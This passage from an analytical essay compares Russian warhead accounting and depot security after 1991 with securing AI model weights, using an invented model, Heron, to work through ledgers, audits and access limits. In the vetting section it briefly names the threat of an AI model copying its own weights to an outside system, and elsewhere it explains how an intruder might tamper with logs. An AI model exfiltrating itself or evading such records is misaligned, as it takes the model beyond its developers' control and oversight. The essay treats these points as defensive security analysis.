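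It also did not settle Ukraine's main worry, which was what happened to the warheads once they reached Russia. Skipalskiy says that the Russians showed Ukrainian observers a building, told them it was the processing facility and let nobody inside. He opposed the transfer and was speaking decades later, so his account needs some caution. If he is right, Ukraine could confirm that a particular warhead had left but not that Russia had destroyed it.

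### What American aid arrived in time for

The delivery dates of the Nunn-Lugar equipment, most of them from Harahan, show that none of it arrived in time for the withdrawal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 1991 | Bush signs the Nunn-Lugar law |
| 5 May 1992 | The last tactical weapons leave Ukraine |
| 17 June 1992 | Russia and the United States agree on armoured blankets |
| July 1992 | The first 200 sets of blankets arrive |
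| June 1993 | Delivery of a further 250 sets is complete |
| January 1994 to April 1996 | A Russian factory fits safety kits to 115 rail cars |
| April 1995 | First agreements with the 12th GUMO itself |

The armoured blankets were the first help that Russia accepted. They were nylon or Kevlar panels that protected warheads in transit against fire and small-arms bullets. The Pentagon acted about as fast as it could after the agreement by taking the first sets from US Army stocks in Europe, but they arrived two months after the withdrawal had ended.

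The rail car kits took longer. Engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on a Russian car shipped to New Mexico and designed a kit of fire detectors, heat insulation and intrusion sensors. The factory at Tver then fitted the kits to 100 cargo cars and 15 guard cars. At two warheads per car, 100 cars are enough for four of the trains that Arbatov and Pinchukov had in mind.

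American diplomacy has a better claim to credit for consolidating the weapons than American equipment does. Bush's pledge gave Gorbachev something to match, and Baker's pressure helped restart the shipments from Ukraine. The promise of money may also have helped, although the evidence for this concerns a later stage, when the warheads still outside Russia were strategic ones. Alexei Arbatov, then deputy chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, thought that Moscow accepted the programme partly because the senators had offered aid to Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan if they ratified the arms treaties, which would return those warheads to Russia.

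The equipment could only make later journeys safer, but there were many of those. Harahan puts the normal replacement of old warheads alone at 1,600 to 1,700 a year. Maslin said in 1995 that the kits had "greatly enhanced" security and fire protection on the way to the dismantling plants. He was well informed, but he was not an independent source because he was the programme's most active Russian supporter.

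### Full depots and a hundred sites

The quick withdrawal left Russia with more warheads than its depots could hold. Many of the secure depots were in the other republics, and the army had to abandon them. De Andreis and Calogero cite Russian specialists who said the remaining depots soon filled up and the army was temporarily putting nuclear weapons into stores built for conventional ammunition. Sokov adds that many sites held more warheads than the safety regulations allowed. Building new depots for weapons that Russia meant to destroy seemed wasteful, but destruction was slow. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 warheads a year, the plants would have needed two to three years to destroy 6,000 new arrivals, even if they did nothing else.

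Consolidation inside Russia also lagged far behind. In September 1994 the Pentagon said that Russia's nuclear forces were still scattered over more than 100 sites, compared with about a dozen for the American arsenal. Harahan cites an estimate of more than 500 Soviet storage sites for warheads and nuclear materials, which the Russian defence ministry planned in the late 1990s to reduce to about 100. The two figures of 100 probably refer to different things, since the first is for forces in 1994 and the second is a later target for storage sites.

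Russia was not always calm either. When war broke out in Chechnya in December 1994, the Russian army ran its operations from the nearby town of Mozdok, which also had a base for strategic nuclear bombers. The withdrawal had left only one government with tactical weapons on its soil, but it had done much less to reduce the number of depots.

### Why moving weights means deleting them

To move a model, the developer's engineers copy the weights to the new site, compare the hashes at both ends, switch users to the new site and then delete the original. Until they delete it, there is an extra copy that could be stolen. If someone postpones the deletion, perhaps to keep a fallback for a week, and then forgets about it, the model is easier to steal than it was before the move.

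Closing a site may not require any transfer. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model with copies in seven places, decides to leave cloud region C. Region A already has the same compressed file, so no weights need to move. But the developer must find 120 chips elsewhere to run the 15 copies that region C was serving, at eight chips each. Spare chips are the counterpart of space in a Russian depot, and they are much more expensive than disk space.

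All of the security gain then comes from the deletion, which is harder than it sounds. The inventory lists one stored copy in Region C, but servers often keep a local copy of a model so they can restart quickly, and storage systems make automatic backups. Ordinary deletion also tends to remove only the file's directory entry, leaving the data on the disk until something overwrites it. If the file was encrypted, destroying every copy of the key is quicker. Convincing an outsider that no copy remains is a separate problem.

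In one respect, weights are easier to move than warheads. A warhead in transit was exposed to crashes, fires and ambushes. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and if the developer encrypts it first and sends the key separately, anyone who intercepts it gets nothing usable. Rules modelled on the Russian convoys would therefore protect the stage that needs it least. The danger is mostly at the two ends, where the machines have to decrypt the weights to run them.

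### Few sites or many

RAND's 2024 report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. Using fewer sites reduces the risk of a loss. If each site has an independent chance *p* of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* sites loses them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a hypothetical *p* of 1 per cent, the yearly risk is 6.8 per cent for seven sites and 3 per cent for three.

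Real sites are not equally secure, so it matters which ones a developer closes. Suppose that six of Heron's sites each have a risk of 0.1 per cent and the bank's data centre has a risk of 5 per cent. The total risk is about 5.6 per cent. Closing two of the six safer sites lowers it to 5.4 per cent, whereas closing the bank's data centre lowers it to 0.6 per cent. A developer that looks only at the number of sites could do a lot of work for almost no benefit.

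The case for consolidation is in one way stronger for weights than it was for warheads. Crowding warheads into a Russian depot raised the possible loss from a single security failure, because a thief might have carried off several. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so the developer can run 40 copies of Heron in one data centre without making a break-in there any worse than if it ran one. For the same reason, closing a site helps more than deleting 20 old checkpoints at a site that keeps the finished model.

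A fire or power failure at a developer's only site would stop the service, and could destroy the model if there were no backup, so a developer probably needs at least two sites. If several different models were kept at one site, a successful thief would also get all of them.

Distance is one of the weaker commercial reasons for having many sites if a model answers in text. Light in optical fibre covers 10,000 kilometres and back in about a tenth of a second, which a user waiting several seconds for an answer will hardly notice. The supply of chips matters more, because a single data centre may not have enough free, and a developer that rents from two cloud companies has to put weights with both. Some customers also have to keep their data within a country or on their own premises. The developer can refuse these customers, but it then loses their revenue, and they may well turn to a competitor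 or to a model with published weights.

A developer that can't give up sites can still centralise storage in the Russian sense, by putting every copy under one security team with one set of rules, wherever the machines are. This is worth doing, but it doesn't reduce the number of buildings a thief can try to rob.

### Copies in other hands

Both leaks RAND counted began with deliberate transfers. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. After the Mistral leak of January 2024, Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had released a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. A watermark, or hidden mark, can help a developer trace a leak, but it can't prevent the leak or bring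 the file back.

Government laboratories have received weights too. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, could use it. In the announcement, OpenAI did not explain how the companies would protect the weights in transit or at the laboratory. A weapons laboratory is presumably harder to steal from than most data centres, so such a transfer may add less risk than one to an ordinary customer.

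Developers routinely transfer model weights to cloud companies. According to the 2025 documentation for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting out other companies' models, Amazon copied each model into accounts run by its own staff in every region offering the service, and the model's developer had no access to those accounts. The main purpose was to keep customers' questions private from the developer, but the arrangement also prevents the developer from counting the copies or deleting one. The developer has to rely on Amazon's assurances, much as Skipalskiy had to rely on Russia's about the building.

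The Ukrainian procedure suggests a partial remedy. For every transfer, the sender and the receiver could each record the hash, the device and the date, and sign the other's record. If the two later disagreed about how many copies the receiver had accepted, they could compare the entries one by one. This would cover declared transfers, but not copies that the receiver made afterwards and did not record.

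## Keeping the count current

An inventory is out of date as soon as a train leaves a depot, so a custodian also needs a ledger, a running record of every event that changes what exists, where it is or who holds it. The 12th GUMO kept its ledger on paper until the Nunn-Lugar programme paid for a computer network, which made it much quicker to notice a missing warhead. A ledger of model weights could not reveal a theft in the same way, but a developer would still have good reasons to keep one.

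### Passports and faxes

Every Soviet warhead travelled with a paper passport. William Moon, who managed American projects on Russian warhead security from 1992 to 2014, described the system for the Stimson Center. Officers made the first entry when the atomic energy ministry handed a new warhead to the 12th GUMO, and the last when the 12th GUMO handed it back at the end of its service. In between, they recorded every movement, component and piece of work.

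*Everything Counts* (2022), a James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies study of how governments might verify limits on tactical weapons, includes a sample warhead passport with columns for the date, place, status, components, operation and personnel. In its invented history, the warhead leaves an assembly plant in November 2001, moves from rail to road two days later, and reaches a disassembly plant in February 2023.

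A warhead's passport shows what has happened to it, but passports are a poor way to count warheads because they are as scattered as the weapons. For totals, the 12th GUMO's headquarters relied on reports that storage sites faxed over secure lines, and the sites sent no update until an operation or shipment was complete. If one depot had struck 50 warheads off its list and the next had not yet added them, the depots' totals would be 50 short, and someone in Moscow would have to establish that the missing warheads were in transit by train. The 12th GUMO estimated that a full audit took two to three weeks.

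Accounts differ on how thorough the physical checks were. General Maslin of the 12th GUMO said in November 1995 that officers removed the seals and inspected every warhead twice a year. *U.S. Assistance Programs for Improving MPC&A in the Former Soviet Union* (Stern, 1996) compares this with the account of an anonymous atomic energy ministry official, who said technicians removed the seals only to test the electronics and did not check that the nuclear material was there. The seals were also poor and easy to forge, so a thief could have replaced a warhead with an imitation and nobody would have noticed for many months.

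Both men may have been right, since officers could have opened every warhead twice a year without testing for plutonium. Maslin was defending his own directorate, and the official worked for a different ministry, so neither was a neutral witness.

### Reading Oracle's code without a pen

American officials first had to persuade the 12th GUMO to accept a computer system. Mike DeMeo, a US Navy commander who worked on the programme from the beginning, recalled that it was at first "hard to give away money", because the Russians saw a scheme behind every offer. *U.S. Military Helps Russia Drawdown Nukes* (Kozaryn, 1998) reports that the relationship improved as the equipment arrived. An inventory system was still more sensitive than a fence, since anyone who could secretly read it would learn where the warheads were.

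The American team began with a demonstration in Moscow. Moon dates it to 1995, while Harahan describes American officials showing a prototype there in the autumn of 1996, which may have been a second event. The team filled a database from the American company Oracle with dummy records based on unclassified historical data about Russian sites. Linked computers represented a control centre and several depots. The Americans then simulated routine events, including shipments, transfers of custody and a complete audit. They proposed to supply the computers and software, and to leave the 12th GUMO to design its own database and load the real data.

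One of the Russians' two main worries was that the software might contain a back door, a hidden way in for American intelligence. After weeks of talks, Oracle agreed to let Russian experts read its source code in a secure room at its headquarters in California. The programme paid for their flights. The experts could not take in electronic devices, or even pen and paper.

The other worry was eavesdropping, because equipment outside a building can pick up the faint signals that computers give off. The programme lined the walls of the server rooms with shielding. American export laws prevented it from sharing classified standards, so it used the best commercial material, which protected the rooms roughly as well as an American room for secret intelligence work. The Russian defence ministry also X-rayed the hardware, reviewed the code and certified each facility before anyone used it.

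These measures could not prove that the system had no back door. A few experts working without notes could easily miss a well-hidden one in a program as large as Oracle's, and they also needed to know that the copies delivered to Russia matched the code they had read. But the Russian ministry supplied its own encryption and communications, which would have made a back door harder to exploit. Moon credits the code inspection and the shielding with much of the trust behind later projects. He ran those projects, so he had a stake in their success, but the Russians later extended the system to more than twice as many sites.

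### From 18 sites to 42

The Automated Inventory Control and Management System took far longer than the demonstration might have led people to expect. According to Harahan, the first plan was for 30 sites for $22.6 million. In June 2001 the Russians dropped the aim of accounting for every weapon in the national stockpile, and the plan changed to 18 sites for about $60 million.

Moon's account for the Stimson Center describes three phases of work. The first, from 2000 to 2005, equipped 18 sites, the second added 13, and the third added 11 storage areas at bases of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based long-range missiles. The programme spent about $115 million, or $2.7 million for each of the 42 sites. The first plan had allowed about $750,000 per site, mainly for computers, software and training. The finished network also had small purpose-built buildings at the storage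 sites, a command centre in Moscow that the Americans could not enter once it was complete, and a backup centre north of the city.

The project began with warheads waiting for dismantlement. Before the third phase, the Pentagon's policy office wanted assurance that the network would not help Russia manage the warheads on its deployed missiles. After that phase, the system covered essentially all the warheads in the 12th GUMO's custody, but not those mounted on missiles. The 42 sites are also far fewer than the 123 warhead storage sites that Harahan lists for 1998, partly because one terminal sometimes served several nearby facilities.

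Even with the network, officers still recorded each action by hand at the bunker, then carried the record to the terminal and typed it in. The software logged every keystroke and attached an authorised code and a time to each update. The designers expected about one transaction a minute, or 1,440 a day.

The 12th GUMO later reported that it could audit the entire inventory in a couple of hours. An audit that fast presumably compares records, since there would hardly be time to open containers. It would quickly expose a warhead that one depot had sent and no other had received, but not an imitation of the kind Stern's official described, because the records for the real warhead would still agree. Officers therefore still needed to inspect the weapons, although they now had a better list to work from.

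The Russians also listed shipping and storage containers as separate items, even when they were empty. Terrorists who obtained a genuine container could use it to pretend they had a warhead, and the 12th GUMO would then have to show that the threat was false. Developers have a more direct reason to list disks that once held weights, since ordinary deletion often leaves the data in place.

### One missing warhead and no missing file

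Whether a custodian uses faxes or a network, the arithmetic of an audit is the same:

discrepancy = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − stock found

Suppose a depot starts the month with 200 warheads, receives 12 and ships 20, so it should have 192 according to its records. If a thief has taken one, the officers will count only 191. The discrepancy might be a clerical error, but somebody has to explain it. The thief would have to falsify the records or leave an imitation behind to avoid it.

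The equation works less well for nuclear material in bulk, because nobody can weigh it perfectly and some sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste. Stern explains that Russian plants ignored any shortfall within a set allowance. A worker at Podolsk, near Moscow, stole one and a half kilograms of highly enriched uranium over a long period by keeping each theft within that allowance. A Russian official compared the system to vodka deliveries, where drivers were allowed to lose a few bottles to breakage. He said the drivers were careful not to break any and kept the permitted number for themselves.

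Plants also kept plutonium off the books in case they missed a later production target. Stern cites an official who said this might have been as much as 10 per cent of output. A thief could take some of it without creating a discrepancy, because the recorded opening stock had never included it. Warheads are easier to account for because they come in whole numbers, so the permitted loss can be zero. But the theft of an unlisted warhead wouldn't create a discrepancy either.

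The equation would not detect the following theft of Heron, the invented model with 32 stored copies. Cloud region A has one compressed file. On the tenth of the month, a thief reads the file and sends a duplicate to his own machine, which gives him a complete model. At the end of the month, staff find the file in its usual place with the right hash. The discrepancy is (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0 for region A and (32 + 0 − 0) − 32 = 0 for all the stored copies together.

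A count detects removal, and it cannot detect copying.

Auditing a model's weights more often or more accurately would not reveal that someone had copied them. The Russian network cut an audit from weeks to hours, but a developer that audited its weights every second would find nothing missing each time. Better scales at Podolsk would have left the worker less room to steal, but even a perfect check of a file gives the same result before and after someone copies it.

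The equation still works for hardware, because a stolen disk is missing from the count. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would make more use of this, because it requires developers to keep the most sensitive weights in enclaves, each inside a single building. Any transfer too large for an enclave's limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted physical media. Each such transfer is a separate event, with an object that staff can number, sign for and count at both ends. But the count covers only the disk, and someone could have copied its encrypted contents on the way.

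For files, the equation needs a change, because sending a file does not reduce the sender's stock:

discrepancy = (opening copies + copies made or received − copies deleted) − copies found

A negative result means that staff have found more copies than the records show. The extra copy could be the one on the engineer's forgotten disk in region B, or a duplicate that an intruder left on one of the developer's servers before sending it out. A count can find such a copy only while it is on a machine that somebody searches.

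### What a ledger of weights must record

A ledger cannot reveal a theft. It is mainly useful after the developer has learned of a break-in in some other way and needs to know which copies the intruder could have reached, who had access to them, and which to delete or lock. Between incidents, it also helps staff find copies that nobody needs any more.

The developer has to start recording before anything goes wrong. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warns that information about a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer knows about it. Since the most capable intruders can stay in a network for years, the ledger probably has to go back years.

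The registry of devices and locations that the code asks for could serve as the ledger's opening page. As ASIS International summarises it, the code also asks companies to prevent unauthorised copying to devices they do not manage. A registry gives the state of things on one day, while a ledger adds how they came to be that way. For weights, it would need an entry for each of these events:

- someone makes an accountable copy, whether by saving a checkpoint, compressing, fine-tuning or backing up
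- a copy moves between sites, with a signature from each end
- a person or program reads a stored file, or loads it onto chips
- the system releases a decryption key
- a manager gives or removes permission to use a copy
- someone deletes a copy, or destroys or removes a disk
- staff carry out a count or correct an earlier entry.

Each entry would have much the same columns as a warhead passport: the time, the place and device, the copy's status, the operation and the people involved. It would give the file's hash instead of the warhead's components. The entry for a temporary copy would also need a deletion date.

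This would not be a burden for Heron's developer. If each of Heron's 85 running copies restarted twice a day, the machines would add 170 loading entries a day, far fewer than the 1,440 daily transactions the designers of the Russian system planned for. Software can write most of the entries, so staff would not have to carry paper records across the site.

A ledger's entries for running copies could also help with monitoring how people use a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that this is difficult because it requires watching every running copy, and suggests confining the weights to a few data centres. The ledger would give monitors a list of the copies to watch, though it would not include a stolen copy running elsewhere.

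### A break-in at region B

Suppose that Heron's developer now keeps such a ledger and encrypts each stored copy with its own key. The engineer in region B makes and forgets the same spare copy. On 10 June the cloud company reports that an intruder has been using the engineer's account, number 17, since 5 June. The ledger for region B contains these entries:

| Entry | Date | Event | Copy | Account |
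|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 3 May | Received from the training site, hash correct | B1, encrypted, on server 4 | 12, approved by 31 |
| 202 | 20 May | Copied and decrypted to investigate a fault, deletion due 22 May | B2, on spare disk 9 | 17, approved by 31 |
| 203 | 4 June | Key released to serving machines, 25 running copies started | B1 | Automatic |
| 204 | 6 June | Whole file read, no key released | B1 | 17 |

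The staff could start by counting the stored copies in region B. The ledger lists two and they find two, so the discrepancy is zero.

The individual entries are more useful. Account 17 had permission to use Heron only in region B, and entry 204 is the only one under that account since the intruder arrived. If the ledger is complete, the staff can start with two stored copies out of 33 instead of searching all seven places.

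Judging from entry 204, the intruder seems to have copied B1. The file was encrypted and the system released no key, so he probably has a terabyte of data that he can't use. The developer destroys the key to B1 in case he later breaks into the system that stores it. Region B then needs a new file with a new key for its 25 running copies, while the 55 in regions A and C keep running. If all three regions had shared one key, destroying it would have affected all 80 copies.

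*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the same general idea, in which an operator accepts that weights can be copied and tries to make them useless without authorised hardware. But the developer can't withdraw the right key without knowing which copy each key belongs to.

Entry 202 is more worrying. No deletion follows it, so an unencrypted copy has been on disk 9 for 19 days longer than planned. The disk was attached to a server that account 17 could reach, and unlike the main storage system, it keeps no record of reads. Staff can wipe the disk at once, but they can't tell from the ledger whether the intruder has already copied the file. The developer has to assume he may have a usable copy of the compressed model. It can still be fairly confident he does not have the full-size file, the checkpoints or the bank's version.

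A simple alert for overdue deletions would have flagged disk 9 two weeks before the intruder arrived. This may be the most valuable thing the ledger could have done, and it would have taken almost no effort.

If a suspicious model appears on the internet a year later, a mark specific to region B's copy could show that it came from there, and the ledger would show who had used that copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists watermarking techniques that still identify a copy after someone has modified it. A skilled thief might remove the mark, so its absence would not rule out region B as the source.

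Experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident response plans third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. A plan to lock every exposed copy is of little use if staff have no record of where the copies are.

### Errors and tampering

An intruder who can edit the ledger will want to remove entry 204. The developer can make this visible by including in each new entry a hash of the one before. If the intruder changes or deletes entry 204, the hash stored in entry 205 no longer matches the entry before it. To hide the change he has to rewrite 205, which alters the hash stored in 206, and so on to the end of the ledger. A program could do that in seconds, so the developer also needs to send the latest hash regularly to somebody outside its network. The rewritten ledger would then fail to match the hash the outsider had kept.

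The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies proposed chaining warhead passports in this way. In its design, the American and Russian governments would exchange only the hashes at first, and reveal some of the underlying entries later. Neither could then alter an old entry without the other noticing.

Chained hashes protect an entry only after someone has written it. They preserve false entries as well as true ones, and they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. The Russian network had this weakness where officers copied handwritten notes into the computer, because the keystroke log would preserve a wrong serial number.

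Many honest errors show up as contradictions. A sender may have signed for a transfer that no receiver has acknowledged, or a copy may have started running without a key being released. The sample passport, for example, lists a limited-life component on 8 January 2023 and omits it on 3 February, with no entry for its removal in between. That may be a simplification in an invented record, but in a real one an auditor should ask who removed the component and where it went.

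Records kept by another company are a stronger check, since an intruder would have to falsify those too. Region B's 25 running copies use eight chips each, so the cloud company should bill for 4,800 chip-hours a day. A bill for 4,992 would suggest that a 26th copy ran all day.

An intruder may also turn off the logging before touching the weights. If the system writes an entry every minute even when nothing has happened, a gap in the entries is a warning. It helps to keep the ledger on a separate machine, run by different administrators from those who manage the weights. Otherwise, one stolen account could be enough to copy the model and erase the evidence.

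The ledger is also a risk, because it lists most of what a thief needs to plan a theft: where each copy is, which copies are unencrypted and whose accounts can open them. It is much smaller than the weights, so a limit on large transfers would not stop someone from copying it out. The 12th GUMO had much the same worry when it sent its experts to read Oracle's code.

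## Guarding sites and limiting who has access

A custodian can use a ledger to see who opened a bunker or read a file, but needs fences, guards and access rules to stop the wrong person from doing either. The Soviet Union built its warhead depots to keep out strangers, but after 1991 the greater danger was that somebody who worked or lived there would help a thief. AI developers also have to worry about insiders and, unlike depot commanders, have to let data leave the building all day.

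### A system built against outsiders

The Soviet army protected its warheads with layers of physical barriers, technical devices and strict procedures. The CIA told Congress in a February 2002 report that Soviet planners had found it virtually unthinkable that an insider would try to steal a weapon. They could safely assume this partly because the depots were in a police state. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes heavy surveillance of workers at Soviet nuclear sites and severe penalties for breaking the rules. When the state weakened, fences could not replace the surveillance and the threat of punishment.

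The 12th GUMO also selected its staff carefully. According to Sokov's 2002 study for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it recruited mostly Slavs, occasionally people from the Baltic republics, and usually avoided everyone else. Ethnicity was a crude test of loyalty. Ukrainians were acceptable as Slavs, but depot staff in Ukraine still changed their allegiance in 1992.

General Valynkin of the 12th GUMO said in August 2000 that nobody had ever tried to steal or seize a nuclear weapon. In October 2001 he said that the authorities had twice that year stopped terrorists from scouting storage sites, and that none of them had got inside. The CIA judged that Russia had kept adequate control of its weapons, although a shortage of money had strained the system.

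An anonymous officer told Russian television in August 2001 that the 12th GUMO's sites were short of staff and that their alarms worked only half the time. One unnamed witness is weak evidence, but Sokov also describes old security equipment and an unreliable power supply, which could disable the alarms.

### Hunger strikes and retired neighbours

Valynkin said in February 1999 that "the greatest problem is the person who works with nuclear warheads," because that person has access and knows the security system.

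Many of these people were desperate. In 1997 the 12th GUMO closed a storage site because its workers had gone on hunger strike, and a year later families from several nuclear units protested over unpaid wages. The defence ministry had paid most of what it owed by early 1999. Even then, according to the anonymous officer, officers rarely earned more than $70 a month, and their wives could not earn a second income because the sites were so far from any town. The 12th GUMO's chief of staff counted 9,500 serving and retired officers without homes. Sokov notes that many officers took second jobs, where a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could easily recruit them.

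The housing shortage weakened security directly. Most key staff lived inside the outer perimeter of their depot, and the law entitled them to a home elsewhere when they retired. If the government did not provide one, they stayed. In the mid-1990s nearly 3,500 retired officers were living inside the 12th GUMO's closed compounds, among friends who were still on duty. At least one of the retired officers arranged for local criminals to enter the innermost zone of a weapons store, where they stole small arms intended for the guards.

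The thieves took no warhead, so Valynkin's statement may still be true, but they reached what was supposed to be the most secure part of the site. A stronger fence would probably not have stopped them, since a man the guards knew had let them in. They might not have got in if he had lived in a flat in another town.

The 12th GUMO responded by using American equipment to test staff for drugs and alcohol and to question them with lie detectors. By May 2000 its training centre had expelled two students because of their drug test results. It also put officers instead of enlisted men in charge of guarding warheads in transit, after seven sentries across the armed forces had left their posts in a single month. The Pentagon supported a personnel reliability programme, which continually checks whether the people who handle weapons are fit and trustworthy. Such checks are better at detecting drug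 use than at identifying officers who need money.

Another defence is the two-person rule, which requires two people to be present whenever anyone handles the protected material. GAO lists it among the quick, cheap measures that American teams introduced at Russian buildings holding uranium and plutonium, which were separate from the warhead depots. The rule works well if the two people are strangers. If one employee in a hundred would steal, and partners are assigned at random, only one pair in 10,000 consists of two thieves. The risk is much higher in a closed compound where everyone has known everyone for twenty years, and the remedy is to keep changing the pairs.

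Staff also have to follow the rules when nobody is watching. American auditors, cited by the CIA, found that employees at a building containing nuclear material left the gate in its new US-funded fence open and unguarded all day because working the combination lock each time was too much trouble.

### Fifty kilometres of fence

After the agreements of April 1995, the United States began buying security equipment for the 12th GUMO's depots, starting with 50 kilometres of triple-layered fencing fitted with microwave sensors and alarms that go off when someone disturbs the fence. According to Moon's account for the Stimson Center, the 12th GUMO was not ready to let Americans learn about its sites, so it shipped and installed the fencing itself. Spread evenly over the 123 warhead storage sites that Harahan lists for 1998, the fencing would have given each about 400 metres, enough to enclose a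 square 100 metres on a side.

This arrangement made the gift acceptable, but it left the Pentagon unable to see whether the fences had been installed. Valynkin was quoted in August 2000 as saying he was troubled that only a third of the new equipment was in use because of a lack of money. Digges (2002), writing for the environmental group Bellona, reported that some fences and sensors were still in their crates.

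Both governments had reasons for the delay. The Pentagon said American law prevented it from paying for work it could not inspect. The Russians said they could not pay the workers themselves, and they did not want American inspectors at secret sites. A source in the FSB, Russia's security service, told Digges that the crates could contain spying equipment. At one point officials discussed accepting a Polaroid of someone standing in front of a new fence with that day's newspaper. This might have been enough to release the money, though it would have proved only that one stretch of fence was standing that day.

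In March 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was meeting its commitments under the programme, because of doubts about Russia's chemical and biological weapons. Kenneth Luongo, a strong critic of the decision who ran an organisation advising both governments on nuclear security, told Digges that Russia had just quietly invited Americans to inspect eight of the sensitive sites and that the decision had ended the visits. Sam Nunn said that the programme had avoided such standoffs in 90 to 95 per cent of cases.

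Estimates of the programme's reach in 2002 differ. Sokov wrote that 47 per cent of the storage facilities had new fences and other equipment bought with American money. Richard Lugar said that 40 per cent of Russia's nuclear storage sites had received help with security and that only 20 per cent had new security systems installed. They may have been counting different sites. Lugar's lower figure is probably more useful for judging how safe the weapons were, because security equipment protects a site only once it is installed.

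### What the auditors found in 2007

By the end of September 2006, the Pentagon and the US Energy Department had spent about $920 million on Russian warhead security. GAO found that they had finished work at 62 of 97 planned sites and meant to complete the rest by the end of 2008.

The number of sites is a poor measure of how much security had improved, because a depot and a pier each count as one site. Only 17 of the 62 sites were permanent, with storage bunkers. The other 45 were temporary, such as rail transfer points and submarine piers. The Energy Department had completed 50 sites for $374 million, or about $7.5 million each. The Pentagon had completed 12 and spent $420 million on site security, or $35 million per site, although this also paid for the computerised inventory, training and staff checks.

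In January 2003 the US National Security Council generally prohibited help to operational sites because it feared strengthening Russia's forces. As a result, the Energy Department planned no further work at 21 warhead sites where it had made only quick improvements.

GAO was most worried about upkeep. The two departments had no agreement with the Russian defence ministry on visits to 44 permanent warhead sites, so they could not tell whether anyone would maintain the equipment there. GAO cited a site that held nuclear material, where American teams finished work in 1998 and Russia then kept them out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, the new equipment was in severe disrepair, and the Energy Department had to spend about $800,000 on it. This was only one site, but sensors at any site need power, spare parts and people who know how to adjust them.

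The departments therefore paid for regional centres where Russians could learn to maintain the equipment themselves, which was a sensible way to reduce the need for visits. They coordinated their funding less well, since the Pentagon planned to stop paying for upkeep in 2011 and the Energy Department in 2013.

Progress reports could mislead as well. The Energy Department told Congress that it had "secured" 175 buildings containing nuclear material, but 51 of them had received only the first, quick round of work, which left out most of the measures against insiders. A developer could make the same mistake by announcing how many of its data centres have new security controls without saying which controls they have.

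### Few people with access, and two to approve

A depot officer who wanted to steal a warhead still had to carry it past the guards, but an AI company employee who can read the weights file may be able to copy it without leaving his desk. The protective measures RAND lists are therefore meant to ensure that very few people can read the file.

RAND sets numerical limits on access at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. At most 20 people may be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 may work with them directly, on a network with no outside connections, and up to 100 may run their own code on them through a connection that returns only a limited amount of data. Everyone else has to use the model through an interface that returns answers but not weights. This would disrupt some research, because much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access.

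The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how strictly to limit access to model weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impossible.

The two-person rule has a digital version. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy of the weights. But software can check only that two accounts have approved, and one intruder may control both. At SL4, RAND therefore requires changes to the code that handles the weights to wait at least 24 hours before taking effect, which gives other staff time to see them and object.

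RAND's SL3 list also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. A strict reading would rule out keeping copies of the invented model Heron in the bank's data centre. The cloud companies would at least have to run Heron on machines that no other customer uses.

The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies. It sets out what those companies would have to build by 2028 or 2029 and does not describe any existing data centre. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

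Against such an attacker, the draft recommends cutting the whole network off from the internet, with still stricter rules for the enclaves inside it that hold the weights. Staff can't type commands directly into an enclave. They have to write and test their code outside, and it can run inside only with a cryptographic signature. The rooms are closer to a warhead bunker than to an ordinary data centre, with interlocking double doors, shielding against stray radio signals and a ban on wireless devices. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

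### Vetting staff and suppliers

The draft also sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Applicants at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. Applicants for the top two levels are also interviewed, as are their referees. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND proposes screening people with access to the weights every six months, and at SL4 it asks for a programme as strict as the US government's for people who handle nuclear weapons. The Pentagon supported the same kind of programme in the 12th GUMO.

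Companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* accepts that they may need government help. Colleagues can also help by reporting worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations, in which somebody had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, although it also suggests that nobody noticed anything in most cases.

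Poverty is less likely to make engineers at AI companies a security risk than it was in Russia, where unpaid wages led to hunger strikes. A foreign government could still bribe them or threaten their relatives. The SL5 draft also has to cover an insider threat that Russian depots did not face, an AI model that tries to copy its own weights to an outside system. Interviews and background checks would not prevent this, but limits on outgoing data might.

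Suppliers need checking because a chip or network device may arrive with a hidden weakness. The draft would have companies test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery and inspect critical hardware for tampering. It requires data sent between two buildings to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The FSB source who distrusted the American crates was applying the same logic, though too much of this caution leaves equipment unused.

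### What developers say they do

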